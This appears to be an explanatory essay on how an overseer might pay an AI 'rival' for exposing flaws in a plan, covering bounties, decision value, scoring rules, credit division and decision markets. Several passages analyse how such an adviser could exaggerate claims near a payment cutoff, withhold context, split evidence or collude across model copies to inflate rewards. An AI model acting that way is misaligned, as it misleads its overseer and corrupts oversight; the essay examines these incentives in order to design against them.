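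*Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) explains why companies just short of a profit adjust their figures while those further away do not. Reporting a profit brings a roughly fixed benefit, such as better terms from lenders and suppliers, but the cost of adjusting the figures grows with the size of the adjustment. The same reasoning applies to the rival. If the overseer measured exactly, and each 0.01 of exaggeration cost the rival 2 in expected penalties, the rival would be willing to exaggerate by up to 0.05 for a bounty of 10. It would therefore exaggerate the backup fault (item c), which needs only 0.017 to reach the threshold, but not the complaint (item a), which needs 0.077.

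Accounting researchers have argued for two decades over whether the shortage of companies reporting small losses shows manipulation. *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (Dechow, Richardson and Tuna, 2003) examined the accounting adjustments that depend most on managers' judgement. Companies with small profits had made unusually large upward adjustments, as the theory predicts, but so had companies with small losses. The shortage did not shrink when the sample was limited to companies whose adjustments had lowered their profits. Dechow and colleagues acknowledged that their measure might be too weak to detect manipulation. They also suggested other explanations, including stock exchanges that prefer to list profitable companies and managers who work harder to avoid a loss.

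Durtschi and Easton, in papers from 2005 and 2009, went further and attributed the gap to how researchers had selected companies and scaled their profits. Burgstahler and Chuk replied with US data for 1990–2009. Durtschi and Easton had sorted unscaled profits into bands of the same width for companies of every size, although a large company can adjust its profit by far more dollars than a small one. When Burgstahler and Chuk widened the bands in proportion to company size, they found a statistically significant gap in the three larger size groups and inconclusive evidence among the smallest companies.

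More recent work makes it unlikely that the gap at zero is purely a statistical illusion. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules on auditing and financial reporting. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) used more than 800,000 quarterly results and found that the gap persisted in quarterly accounts, which US companies need not have audited. Neither study can prove that the law was the cause, but we would expect this pattern if checking deters exaggeration. It suggests that an overseer who audits claims near her cutoff could reduce the crowding there.

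Sales quotas are closer to a bounty, because many salespeople earn a bonus for reaching a yearly target. Paul Oyer's *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998) studied US manufacturers whose financial years ended in different months, which let him separate year-end effects from seasonal ones such as Christmas. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a financial year and lower at the start of the next. This is consistent with salespeople rushing or discounting deals to reach a quota, though Oyer inferred it from company sales, not individual pay records.

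People will also sacrifice real value to reach a target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 55% said they would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing the quarter's expected earnings. A rival paid only above a threshold might similarly neglect a promising search to work on a claim that falls just short of it. All of this evidence concerns people and companies. Whether an AI rival would try to get claims just over the threshold probably depends on how its developers trained it and how much it knows about the threshold.

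### Softening the cutoff

The overseer could wait until the rival has finished and then judge all its claims together, for a single bounty. The rival would gain nothing from how it packaged its claims, but it would also gain nothing from searching further once it had enough to pass the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.15 and a bounty of 10, it would again spend 5 to find the complaint and the backup fault, file them and stop, and the overseer would approve the plan.

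Raising the joint cutoff to 0.30 solves this, because a shift of 0.30 takes her from 0.80 to 0.50, where she is about to change her mind. The cheapest items that pass together are then the complaint and the load test, which cost the rival 13. A bounty of 14 therefore gets her both, and she rejects the plan. The drawback is that the rival could spend 12 finding the load test, find nothing else and earn nothing. A rival that foresees this may not start searching. She also has to know roughly how much evidence it would take to change her mind.

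The overseer could also hide the cutoff by drawing it at random for each claim, from anywhere between 0.05 and 0.25, so that the rival can no longer aim at 0.15. With the same measurement error as before, overstating by 0.03 now gains the rival 1.4 for the backup fault instead of 2.4, but it gains 1.2 for the complaint and 0.8 for the load test, both slightly more than before. Hiding the cutoff therefore mostly spreads the temptation to overstate across the claims. Whichever way the overseer chooses her cutoff, a rival that could push a claim from certain failure to certain success would gain the full 10.

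The best-known formal argument for secrecy in incentive pay is *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer. In their model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. He would concentrate on the easier one if he knew how much each paid, but the employer hides the rates, so he is uncertain which task will pay more and protects himself by dividing his effort more evenly. The employer gains most from this when she needs both tasks done well and the worker strongly dislikes risk. The model has no cutoff, so it supports a hidden cutoff only by analogy. It would apply better to an overseer who did not tell the rival which parts of the records she cared about most.

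For a rival that cares only about its average earnings, a hidden cutoff is equivalent to a visible slope. Instead of drawing a cutoff between 0.05 and 0.25, the overseer could pay nothing for a shift of 0.05, 10 for a shift of 0.25, and amounts that rise in a straight line between the two. The average payment for every claim would be the same. The rival can check the slope, but with a hidden cutoff it has to trust that the overseer did not raise the cutoff after reading the claim, unless she commits to the number in advance. Both methods, however, let small claims earn money again. With exact measurement, the complaint would earn 1.1, just more than it costs to find.

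### The case for a straight line

If the slope covers every shift, with no minimum or maximum, pay is linear. Suppose the overseer pays 40 per unit of belief shift. The three items together move her by 0.492, so they earn 19.7, and the rival gets the same sum whether it files them singly, in pairs or all at once. Overstating any item by 0.03 gains 1.2, so linear pay still rewards exaggeration but no longer makes it especially profitable at any particular point.

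The classic argument for linear pay comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). James Mirrlees had shown in the 1970s that a cutoff can work extremely well in a simple model. If a worker chooses his effort once, before he knows how lucky he will be, an employer can get nearly ideal effort by threatening a severe penalty for very bad results. Holmström and Milgrom let the worker adjust his effort over time as he sees his results accumulate. A cutoff then gives him uneven incentives, because he slackens whenever he is sure to pass or sure to fail. Under their assumptions, the best contract is linear, paying a fixed amount plus a constant share of the total.

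A rival that searches records is more like Holmström and Milgrom's worker, since it usually knows what it has found before it decides whether to continue. But their proof also requires that the worker's attitude to risk not change with his earnings, and that luck affect his output by small, steady amounts. The condition about luck might not hold for a rival, which could search for a long time and then find one decisive document. Unlike their worker, who can raise the total only by producing more, a rival can also raise it by exaggerating.

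The most doubtful assumption for the overseer is that every unit of output is worth the same to the person paying. Here the output is belief shift, paid at 40 per unit. A rival that files the load test first earns 9.1 for it, although the overseer still approves the plan. If it then files the backup fault, it earns only 6.9, although this item makes her reject a plan with an expected loss of 20.

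## Paying in proportion to decision value

The overseer wants to make better choices, and belief shift is only a proxy for that. She could instead pay the rival a share of the decision value. If the share is one half, the rival earns 10 for evidence that improves her expected payoff by 20, and nothing for evidence that doesn't change her choice.

### Value before and after seeing the evidence

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the standard formula in 1966. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal some uncertain quantity, and asked how much the offer is worth:

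value before seeing the evidence = expected payoff if she chooses after seeing it − expected payoff if she chooses without it

*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints Howard's 1967 follow-up, which applies the formula to a company bidding for a contract. The company knows neither its own costs nor the lowest competing bid. Its best bid gives it an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact costs would add only 1/96 to that, even though it would remove a lot of uncertainty, while learning the competing bid would add 27/96. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains combined, so the two facts are weak complements.

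Suppose a search of the records would turn up either all three of the complaint (item a), the failed load test (item b) and the backup fault (item c), or none of them. It would find them with probability 0.9 if the plan is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound, so finding them multiplies the odds of a flaw by 9, as in the running example. This would happen 26% of the time, and the overseer would then reject a plan with an expected loss of 38.5. Otherwise she would approve the plan, as she would have without the search. The search is therefore worth 0.26 × 38.5 = 10 to the overseer before anyone runs it.

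Once she has seen the evidence, the formula becomes:

value after seeing the evidence = expected payoff of her new choice − expected payoff of her old choice, both judged on her new belief

The package is then worth 0 − (−38.5) = 38.5. Both terms need to be expected values under the new belief. An overseer who compared the +60 she used to expect from approving with the 0 she gets from rejecting would conclude that the evidence had made her 60 worse off, even though approving is worth −38.5 given what she now knows.

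The two formulas agree on average, since the value before the search is the average of the value after it over everything the search might show. A bounty pays by the value after, so it can be large for a damaging find, but its average can't exceed 20. Even knowing for certain whether the plan was sound would be worth only 20 in advance, because she would approve the 80% of plans that are sound and expect 80 instead of 60.

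Neither formula uses the eventual outcome, and good evidence can lead to a worse result. In Howard's bidding example, the company has a 7 in 32 chance of making less profit because it knew its costs. It might learn that its costs are low, bid low, and win a contract it would have won at a higher price. Likewise, an overseer who rejects the plan after seeing all three items still has a 31% chance of rejecting a sound one.

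### The cutoff inside the formula

Each item in the example is worth nothing alone, because the overseer still approves after seeing it. Items b and c are worth 20 together, and all three are worth 38.5. So payment by decision value also has a cutoff, at the belief where the overseer's decision changes.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives the general rule for a choice between two actions. Evidence that moves the decision maker's belief without crossing the cutoff between the actions has no value. If the belief crosses the cutoff, the value is proportional to the distance between the cutoff and the new belief. The overseer's cutoff is 0.50 and each unit of distance is worth 200 to her, so evidence that takes her belief across the cutoff to 0.40 is worth 200 × 0.10 = 20.

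Unlike the bounty above a materiality threshold, this payment is zero at the cutoff and rises steadily from there, so a claim that barely reverses the decision earns very little. For example, evidence that takes her from 0.80 to 0.49 is worth 2.

However, the payment does jump with her starting belief, so a small disagreement about that belief can decide whether the rival earns a lot or nothing. If she thinks the plan is 51% likely to be sound and new evidence takes her to 10%, the evidence is worth 80. If she starts at 49%, she would have rejected the plan anyway, so evidence that takes her to 10% is worth nothing.

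The cutoff also makes searching risky for the rival. At the search costs used earlier, finding all three items costs 17. With a half share, the rival earns 19.2 for them, a profit of about 2. If it finds only the load test, it loses 12. A share below 44% would not cover its costs even if it found everything.

### Averaging over many decisions

The cutoff is so sharp partly because the overseer has only two options. Suppose she could also try the new payments system in one office, for a payoff of +50 if the plan is sound and −10 if it is flawed. Full approval is now best if her probability that the plan is sound is above 0.643, the one-office trial is best between 0.167 and 0.643, and rejection is best below 0.167. The load test alone, which was worthless when she could only approve or reject, lowers her probability to 0.571, so she switches from full approval to the trial and gains 10 in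 expected payoff.

Frankel and Kamenica prove that when only two states of the world are possible, such as "sound" and "flawed", any decision is equivalent to a collection of yes-or-no decisions with different cutoffs. The one-office option in effect splits the overseer's decision into two, with cutoffs at 0.643 and 0.167. More options mean more cutoffs, and with enough of them the steps approach a smooth curve.

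The curve is simple if the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call the old belief p and the new belief q. A decision whose cutoff r lies between them gains |q − r| from the evidence, and any other decision gains nothing. The gain is zero for a cutoff at q and rises in a straight line to |q − p| for a cutoff at p. Averaging over all cutoffs therefore gives the area of a triangle whose base and height are both |q − p|:

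average decision value = (q − p)² / 2

This formula sets the difference between approving a sound plan and approving a flawed one at 1. In the example the difference is 200, so the average value is 100 × (q − p)². An overseer might use this average if the same evidence will inform many decisions that require different levels of confidence, or if she does not yet know how cautious she must be.

| Items filed together | Approve or reject only | With the one-office option | Averaged over all cutoffs |
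|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| b | 0 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| a and c | 0 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| a and b | 5.9 | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| b and c | 20.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| a, b and c | 38.5 | 46.9 | 24.2 |

Averaging keeps payments for trivia low without a threshold. The load test shifts the overseer's belief about three times as far as the complaint does but earns about ten times as much, because the formula squares the shift. Even if the overseer paid the full value, the complaint alone would earn 0.5, less than it costs to find.

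The average decision value is closely related to proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for instance, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the expected penalty is calculated using the new belief q, replacing the forecast p with q reduces it by (q − p)², which is twice the average decision value. So an overseer who pays by average decision value is paying for improvements in her own forecast.

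Other scoring rules give more weight to some cutoffs than to others. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Frankel and Kamenica show that it gives a cutoff r a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)), which is much larger near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 is worth over 50 times as much under the logarithmic score as a fall of the same size from 0.50, while both are worth the same under the Brier score. An overseer who approves only plans that are almost certainly safe should probably prefer the logarithmic score.

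For a single decision with known payoffs, though, averaging distorts the price. The load test alone earns a payment even though it doesn't change the overseer's decision to approve, and the full set earns 24.2 when it is worth 38.5 to her.

### Packaging still matters

If the overseer values each claim as it arrives, against the record so far, the total value for a rival that has found all three items depends on the order in which it files them. If it files b, then a, then c, only the complaint (item a) earns anything, and the total is 5.9. The total is 20 if it files b, c, a, and 38.5 if it files a and c before b or all three at once. Averaging over cutoffs does not remove this dependence, since the items are still worth about 9 if the rival files them as b, c, a and 24.2 if it files them together.

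Frankel and Kamenica show that no measure of information can always give the same total whatever order the evidence comes in, unless the measure is always zero or breaks a basic condition, such as never being negative. Decision value does guarantee that the order makes no difference on average, before anyone knows what the evidence will show.

The linear payment of 40 per unit of belief shift has the opposite problem. The total doesn't depend on the order of these three items, because they all point the same way, but the expected payment does depend on the route the rival takes to the same conclusion. Suppose the rival can get conclusive proof of whether the plan is sound. From a starting belief of 0.80, the expected payment is 12.8. If the rival first runs a load test that fails 30% of the time when the plan is flawed and 10% of the time when it is sound, and then gets the proof, the expected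 payment rises to 14.7. The overseer ends up equally certain but also pays for the intermediate shifts in her belief. Under the averaged decision value, both routes are worth 16.

That guarantee protects her from a rival that does not yet know what it will find, but not from one that has already read the records and can choose how or when to file them.

### Dividing the credit

If one rival finds all three items, the overseer can value them together and pay that rival the total, but if three rivals find one each, she has to decide how much each one earned. Suppose she values the items only once all three are on the record, when rejecting the plan is worth 38.5 more than approving it.

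| How she divides the 38.5 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the item that flips the decision, filed b, a, c | 38.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All to the item that flips the decision, filed b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 38.5 |
| All to the item that flips the decision, filed a, c, b | 0 | 38.5 | 0 |
| To each item, what its removal would cost | 0 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 6.4 | 25.6 | 6.4 |

Paying the item that flips the decision can give the whole sum to the complaint, the weakest evidence of the three.

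She could instead pay for each item what she would lose if it were removed from the full record. Without the load test she would approve, so it earns 38.5. Removing only the complaint earns it nothing, because the load test and the backup fault would still lead her to reject. The backup fault earns nothing for the same reason. The complaint and the backup fault are substitutes once she has the load test. But this method overpays for complements. If the record held only the load test and the backup fault, removing either would lead her to approve, so each would earn 20, and she would owe 40 for evidence worth 20.

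The Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging each item's contribution over every order in which the items could have arrived. Three items can arrive in six orders. The load test changes the decision in four of them, and the complaint and the backup fault change it in one each, so the load test gets two thirds of the credit and the others get one sixth each. The shares always add up to the total, and no rival gains by filing first or last.

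A rival can still earn more by splitting one item into several. Suppose the record holds only the complaint and the load test, which are worth 5.9 together. Neither is enough alone, so each gets half. If the rival with the load test splits it into two equally strong parts, and the overseer needs both parts and the complaint before she will reject, each of the three items gets a third. The rival's share rises from one half to two thirds. The overseer could divide the credit among rivals instead of items, but a rival could then gain the same way by submitting the parts from two accounts.

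### A rival that leaves out the context

Paying by decision value also gives the rival a reason to hide evidence. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) studies buyers who can inspect information before they pay for it. Inspection solves the old problem that buyers cannot judge information without seeing it, but the paper shows that this is not enough if the seller knows something else that would change how the buyer interprets the information.

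In one example, a buyer forecasts an event with a 10% chance of happening, and the logarithmic score determines her payoff. The seller knows a striking fact that would raise her forecast to 40%, and context that would then lower it to 20%. If the seller is paid by how much the information improves the forecast, it earns more by revealing the fact and withholding the context.

The paper gives the gains for the case where the event happens. The striking fact alone earns log 0.4 − log 0.1 = 1.39, and the fact with its context earns log 0.2 − log 0.1 = 0.69. The expected gains are more relevant, because the buyer does not know whether the event will happen. They are 0.311 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the fact alone and 0.044 nats for the fact with its context. The temptation to leave out the context is even greater in expectation, because the fact alone earns seven times as much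 as it does with its context, rather than twice as much.

The fact alone makes the buyer's forecast worse, yet the seller would collect 0.311 for supplying it. If the true chance given all the evidence is 20%, a forecast of 40% scores 0.047 lower on average than her original forecast of 10%.

The same can happen to the overseer. Suppose the records also show that the system passed a repeat of the load test, and that seeing this result would halve the odds of a flaw. The rival files the failed test and the backup fault but omits the repeat. The overseer's belief falls to 0.40, she rejects the plan, and the rival earns 10 at a half share. If the rival had also filed the repeat, her belief would have been 0.571, she would have approved the plan, and the rival would have earned nothing. She therefore pays the rival 10 and also loses the 14.3 that approving would be worth on the full record.

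It can also raise the measured value by adding evidence that doesn't change the decision. The load test and the backup fault are enough to make her reject, so the complaint does not affect her choice. But filing the complaint with them raises the measured value from 20 to 38.5, because rejection now seems to avoid a larger loss.

A suspicious buyer has some defence. In the example, the context could instead have strengthened the striking fact and raised the forecast to 50%, and a seller with such context would have shown it. The unravelling argument therefore applies too, but only if the buyer knows that the seller has some context to show.

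### Valuing every statement on the final record

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose two remedies. For information that sellers already have, they design a market in which the buyer's AI helper can buy further comments on whatever is for sale and must consider them when it makes the final choice. In one example, a buyer deciding what to eat learns that legumes are toxic, and a further comment explains that boiling removes the toxins. If the helper uses the comment only to judge whether the warning is worth buying, the buyer avoids legumes and eats rice, although boiled legumes would have been better. The paper proves that a buyer who has not yet seen the offers would expect to do at least as well when the comments also inform the final choice as under any other arrangement that relies only on purchased information.

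The other remedy is for training AI systems, where producing the information may be costly. The paper calls it the marginal value mechanism, and it works like this:

1. The overseer notes what she would choose with no advice.
2. An adviser makes a statement, and she notes what she would choose now.
3. Another copy of the same AI system, with the same knowledge, may add a statement. She notes her choice again.
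4. Further copies take turns until one of them expects to gain nothing by speaking.
5. She then looks back with the whole record in front of her. She pays each adviser the expected payoff of the choice she noted after its statement, minus that of the choice she noted just before, minus the cost of the statement.

In the forecasting example, if an adviser reveals only the striking fact, another copy can add the context and earn 0.092 for moving the forecast from 40% to 20%. The first adviser then receives −0.047, because its statement made the forecast worse when judged on the full record. It does better to reveal the fact and the context together and earn 0.044.

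When the rival hides the repeat test, its filing makes the overseer reject, and the next adviser's filing makes her approve again. Approving is worth 14.3 on the final record, so at full value the rival's reward is −14.3 and the next adviser's is +14.3. The negative reward is important because if the overseer could never pay less than zero, the rival would risk nothing by hiding the test. It would be paid if nobody noticed and get nothing if somebody did. Negative rewards are easy to use in training, but an overseer who hires a rival as an outside service would probably need a deposit to deduct them from.

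In equilibrium, the first adviser makes a statement that nobody can profitably extend, and every later adviser stays silent. An extension is unprofitable if a further reply would make it lose money, provided that reply would itself survive further replies. If several statements pass this test, the first adviser chooses the one that looks most valuable by itself. The overseer therefore has to be ready to call in more advisers, even though none of them will say anything.

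The result holds only if there is no fixed last round. The advisers' payments add up to the value of moving from the overseer's original choice to her final one, judged on the final record, so copies that cooperated could stop after the striking fact and share 0.311 instead of 0.044. The authors expect that this won't happen because another copy could join in, but that assumes each copy cares only about its own reward, which is not guaranteed for copies of one model. The proof also works backwards from the end of the exchange, even though the exchange has no set end. The paper includes working software for the market but no trials of how AI advisers respond to the rewards.

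If rivals hold different pieces of evidence, the mechanism has trouble dividing credit. It pays for whichever statement changes the decision, so a rival that files the load test first earns nothing and the next one to speak collects 38.5, so each would rather let another go first. The equilibrium result avoids this problem by assuming that every adviser knows everything.

### True evidence that costs too much to defend

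Even when that assumption holds, the mechanism does not always bring out the best evidence, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with a counterexample. The overseer chooses between options 0 and 1, and the better option is worth 1 more than the other. She starts out favouring option 0, but on the full evidence option 1 is better. The advisers know three relevant facts:

- Fact 1 favours option 1 and is cheap to reveal.
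- Fact 2 undermines fact 1, so that option 0 looks better again. It is also cheap.
- Fact 3 undermines fact 2 and restores the case for option 1, but revealing it costs 100.

Ideally, an adviser would reveal fact 1, which would lead the overseer to the right choice at almost no cost. But another adviser could then reveal fact 2 and earn about 1, because the facts on the record would then favor option 0. Defending fact 1 with fact 3 would earn 1 and cost 100, so nobody would do it. The adviser that revealed fact 1 would end up with about −1. It foresees this and says nothing, so the overseer chooses the wrong option.

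Something similar could happen with the failed load test. If a rival raised it, the original adviser might reply, truthfully, that the test used an old version of the software. If the current version has the same fault but proving it would take an expensive new test, the rival may decide not to mention the failed test.

Paying for the defence would not help in the counterexample, because the overseer would spend 100 to gain 1. If the right choice were worth 150 more instead of 1, an adviser would gain 50 by revealing fact 3, and fact 1 would be safe to reveal. The authors hope to prove, but have not yet proved, that the loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right information. If they are right, an overseer could trust the mechanism most where advisers can check a disputed fact with little effort, such as by rerunning a test.

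## Whether decision value can be estimated

To pay by decision value, the overseer has to know her payoffs, what she believed before and after seeing the evidence, what she would have done without it, and whether it would have reached her anyway. The running example assumes she knows all of this. In practice, she can learn some of it easily but can do little better than guess at the rest.

### What the overseer has to know

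Payoffs are easiest to estimate when the decision is routine and the stakes are financial. A company that approves hundreds of supplier contracts a year can look up what the bad ones cost. A single move to a new payments system is much harder to put a figure on, because a failure might drive customers away. The payoffs also determine how confident the overseer must be to approve a plan. If approving a flawed plan lost 150 instead of 100, her belief that the plan is sound would have to be at least 0.6. The failed load test (item b), which lowers that belief to 0.571, would reverse her decision by itself and be worth 7.1 instead of nothing.

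The decision-maker can record her starting belief before the rival files anything. Her belief afterwards is harder to establish, because nobody can check a single stated probability. Over many similar decisions, she can check whether about 80% of the plans she rated at 0.80 turned out to be sound, but only for plans that went ahead.

A human overseer can establish what she would have done without the rival's claims by making a provisional decision before she opens them. She can't forget what she has read, and once she has learned of a failed test, she may misremember how confident she was. If the overseer is an AI system, its operator can run it again without the evidence. The alternative may also have been less drastic than approval. For example, a committee that was going to ask for another month of tests was in less danger than the formula assumes.

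The hardest question is usually whether the evidence would have surfaced anyway, because the overseer can't observe what would have happened without the rival's report. Suppose a trial run next week had a 75% chance of exposing both the load problem and the open fault in the backup software (item c) before the company committed itself. The report would then change the final decision in only a quarter of cases, so its value would fall from 20 to 5. The overseer could have several rivals search the same records separately and count how many find each item. She could then estimate how likely another rival was to find it, but not whether an engineer would have spoken up.

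### Small errors and large differences

The value of reporting the load test and the backup fault together is very sensitive to these inputs.

| What changes | Belief after seeing b and c | Value of reporting both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.400 | 20.0 |
| The overseer overstates her final belief by 0.05 | 0.450 | 10.0 |
| She understates it by 0.05 | 0.350 | 30.0 |
| She overstates it by more than 0.10 | above 0.500 | 0 |
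| Her starting belief is 0.85, not 0.80 | 0.486 | 2.9 |
| Her starting belief is 0.75 | 0.333 | 33.3 |
| The load test doubles the odds of a flaw instead of tripling them | 0.500 | 0 |
| The load test multiplies them by 4 | 0.333 | 33.3 |
| Approving a flawed plan costs 150, not 100 | 0.400 | 50.0 |

Few engineers could say confidently whether a failed load test should double, triple or quadruple the odds of a flaw, yet the decision value ranges from 0 to 33.3 across those estimates.

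The errors don't cancel out, either. Measured value can't fall below zero, so if a claim leaves the overseer at exactly 0.50, errors can raise the rival's payment but never lower it. Such a claim has a true value of zero, but its measured value averages 4.0 when the standard error in her final belief is 0.05, and 8.0 when it is 0.10. The bias is much smaller for claims that take her well past the cutoff. At a true belief of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.05, the average is 20.1 instead of 20.

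### Results that nobody sees

The overseer often can't estimate the decision value of an exposure by waiting to see how things turn out. If the rival's evidence leads her to reject the plan, she receives 0 and never learns whether the plan would have failed. The most useful exposures tend to lead to rejection, because the original adviser mostly hides bad news. There are exceptions, such as an investor who decides against buying a share but can still look up its price a year later.

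Research on decision markets deals with the same difficulty. In these markets, people bet on what each option would lead to, and a decision maker then picks one. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied an expert who forecasts each option's chance of success, knowing that the decision maker will choose the most promising one. Only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against an outcome.

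Suppose the overseer is choosing between two suppliers and pays the expert by the Brier score. The expert knows that supplier A has a 60% chance of success and supplier B only 10%. If he says so, she chooses A and his expected penalty is 0.24. If he claims that A's chance is 5%, she chooses B and his expected penalty falls to 0.09, because B's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that he lied about A, because A is never tried. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike can prevent this when she always picks the most promising option. They constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert, but found that in a market with several experts, a trader can gain by exaggerating the chances of a worse option.

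One solution is for the decision maker to choose at random some of the time. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder, 2011) showed that forecasters have an incentive to be honest if every option has some chance of being chosen and she scales up the scores in proportion to how unlikely the chosen option was. Giving an option a smaller chance raises the amount she might have to pay if it is chosen.

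In the running example, the overseer could randomly approve 5% of the plans that she would otherwise reject. Once she has seen all three omitted items, approving a plan has an expected loss of 38.5, so this would cost her about 1.9 per plan she would otherwise reject. She could give the rival half the decision value on average by paying it only for the randomly approved plans. She would pay it 1,000 if such a plan failed and charge it 1,000 if the plan succeeded. The payment would average 19.2 across all the plans she would otherwise reject, which is the intended half share, but few rivals could accept those terms. Cutting the random approvals to 1% would reduce her cost to 0.4 but raise the payment and the charge to 5,000 each.

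She could also use random approvals to study her decisions, without tying payments to them. If all the rejected plans resembled this one, about 85 random approvals would bring the standard error of the average loss down to 10. If she approved 5% of rejected plans at random, she would need about 1,700 rejected plans, and the approvals would cost roughly 3,300. A large online shop might accept this for small changes to its website, but a hospital could not approve treatments it believed to be harmful.

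*Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, offers a way to avoid the estimate. The paper examines which payments lead an expert to recommend the best action when the decision maker sees only the result of the action she takes. The solution is, in effect, to give or sell the expert shares in the project.

Suppose the rival holds a half share in the overseer's payoff. It earns 50 if she approves a sound plan, loses 50 if she approves a flawed one, and gets nothing if she rejects. If it has found all three items and keeps quiet, it expects to lose 19.2. Revealing them avoids that loss, so the rival gains exactly half the decision value, and nobody has to estimate that value. The share also removes the incentive to hide the passed repeat of the load test, since the rival now profits when she approves a sound plan.

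But a share pays the rival for good plans as well as for useful evidence. At a belief of 0.80, half the expected payoff is 30, so the overseer would owe the rival 30 on average even if it never searched. She could charge 30 for the share up front, but a rival that had already found the load test would then refuse to buy. The rival also isn't paid until the result is known, which may take years. The scheme looks more practical for training AI systems on simulated decisions, where the developer can assign shares and reveal the results at once.

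### Paying for persuasion

An overseer who can't rely on outcomes has to use beliefs. If she uses her own, the measurement is circular, because the rival's pay depends on a belief it is trying to change. At a half share, every 0.01 by which the rival lowers her belief below 0.50 earns it 1, whether it persuades her with evidence or with alarming language. Exaggerating to move her from 0.40 to 0.30 earns it an extra 10, and because she has rejected the plan, no later result will reveal the exaggeration.

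She could let a separate assessor set the payment. The assessor would see the evidence with a neutral description and none of the rival's arguments, while she would hear everything before deciding. This deals with exaggeration better than with missing context, because the rival would still choose which evidence the assessor saw. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's mechanism invites further advisers to add missing context, but it too relies on the overseer's judgement of the final record.

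The overseer can also run a partial check that requires no outcomes. If her beliefs are accurate, her average belief before the rival reports should equal her average belief afterwards, including plans on which the rival finds nothing. In the earlier example, a search finds all three items 26% of the time and lowers her belief to 0.308. The other 74% of the time, the rival finds nothing, which should raise her belief to 0.973 and keep the average at 0.80.

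If she stays at 0.80 whenever the rival finds nothing, her average belief drops to 0.672. A persistent drop like that means something is wrong. She may be starting out too confident or giving too little weight to empty searches, or the rival may be persuading her to lower her belief too far, but she can't tell which from the averages.

### Attempts to measure what information is worth

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether language models can value information by reading it. The researchers built a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, that sold passages from 725 research papers to AI buyers, each with a budget and questions to answer. A buyer could read a passage before deciding whether to pay. If the buyer declined, the software erased the passage from its memory. The researchers had generated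 each question from a particular passage, so they knew which passage contained the answer.

Llama 2 bought only the right passage about 18% more often when it could read the passages instead of only the titles. The improvement was about 17% for GPT-4 and about 5% for GPT-3.5. A buyer running on Llama 2 also produced better answers for the same spending.

The buyers had several biases. The order of the passages affected all three models, though GPT-4 the least. When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 chose sensibly only if the prompt had it stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money. When one wording cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes. Llama 2 also tended to avoid the cheapest passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of poor quality.

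An overseer with these biases might pay twice for the same finding worded differently, or value a claim differently because of its position in the list. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also measured the quality of answers, with GPT-4 as the main judge, rather than the value of a decision.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to estimating decision value. It measured how much a signal, such as an AI prediction, could add to the decisions that people or AI systems already make. The method requires past cases with known outcomes and a stated payoff. One statistical model predicts the outcome from the existing decisions alone, and another from the decisions and the signal together. For each past case, the researchers find the best action under each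 prediction and compare the payoffs. The signal's value is the average difference.

Researchers tested a measure of how much value an AI model adds to people's own guesses. In their experiment, 421 people guessed house prices with help from one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. By the researchers' measure, that model added about three quarters more value than the other. Yet people's errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the more valuable model and by 6.0 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap became clear only when the display highlighted the features that carried the extra information. Errors then fell by 6.9 points with the more valuable model and by 5.3 with the other.

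The method measures what an ideal decision maker could gain from a signal, and real ones may gain much less. Guo and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%. An overseer who paid a rival by ideal value would pay for improvements that her decisions never showed. If she paid only for actual improvements, the rival would lose money whenever she failed to understand good evidence.

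The estimate also depends on the statistical model. On a dataset of about 30,000 chest X-rays, three standard methods valued the same information at 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The highest figure is over 40% above the lowest, even though the dataset contains far more past cases than most overseers will ever have. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), who presented an earlier version of the framework in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, acknowledge that it can detect complements only among signals in the data. For example, if nobody had recorded failed load tests, information about a backup fault might look worthless.

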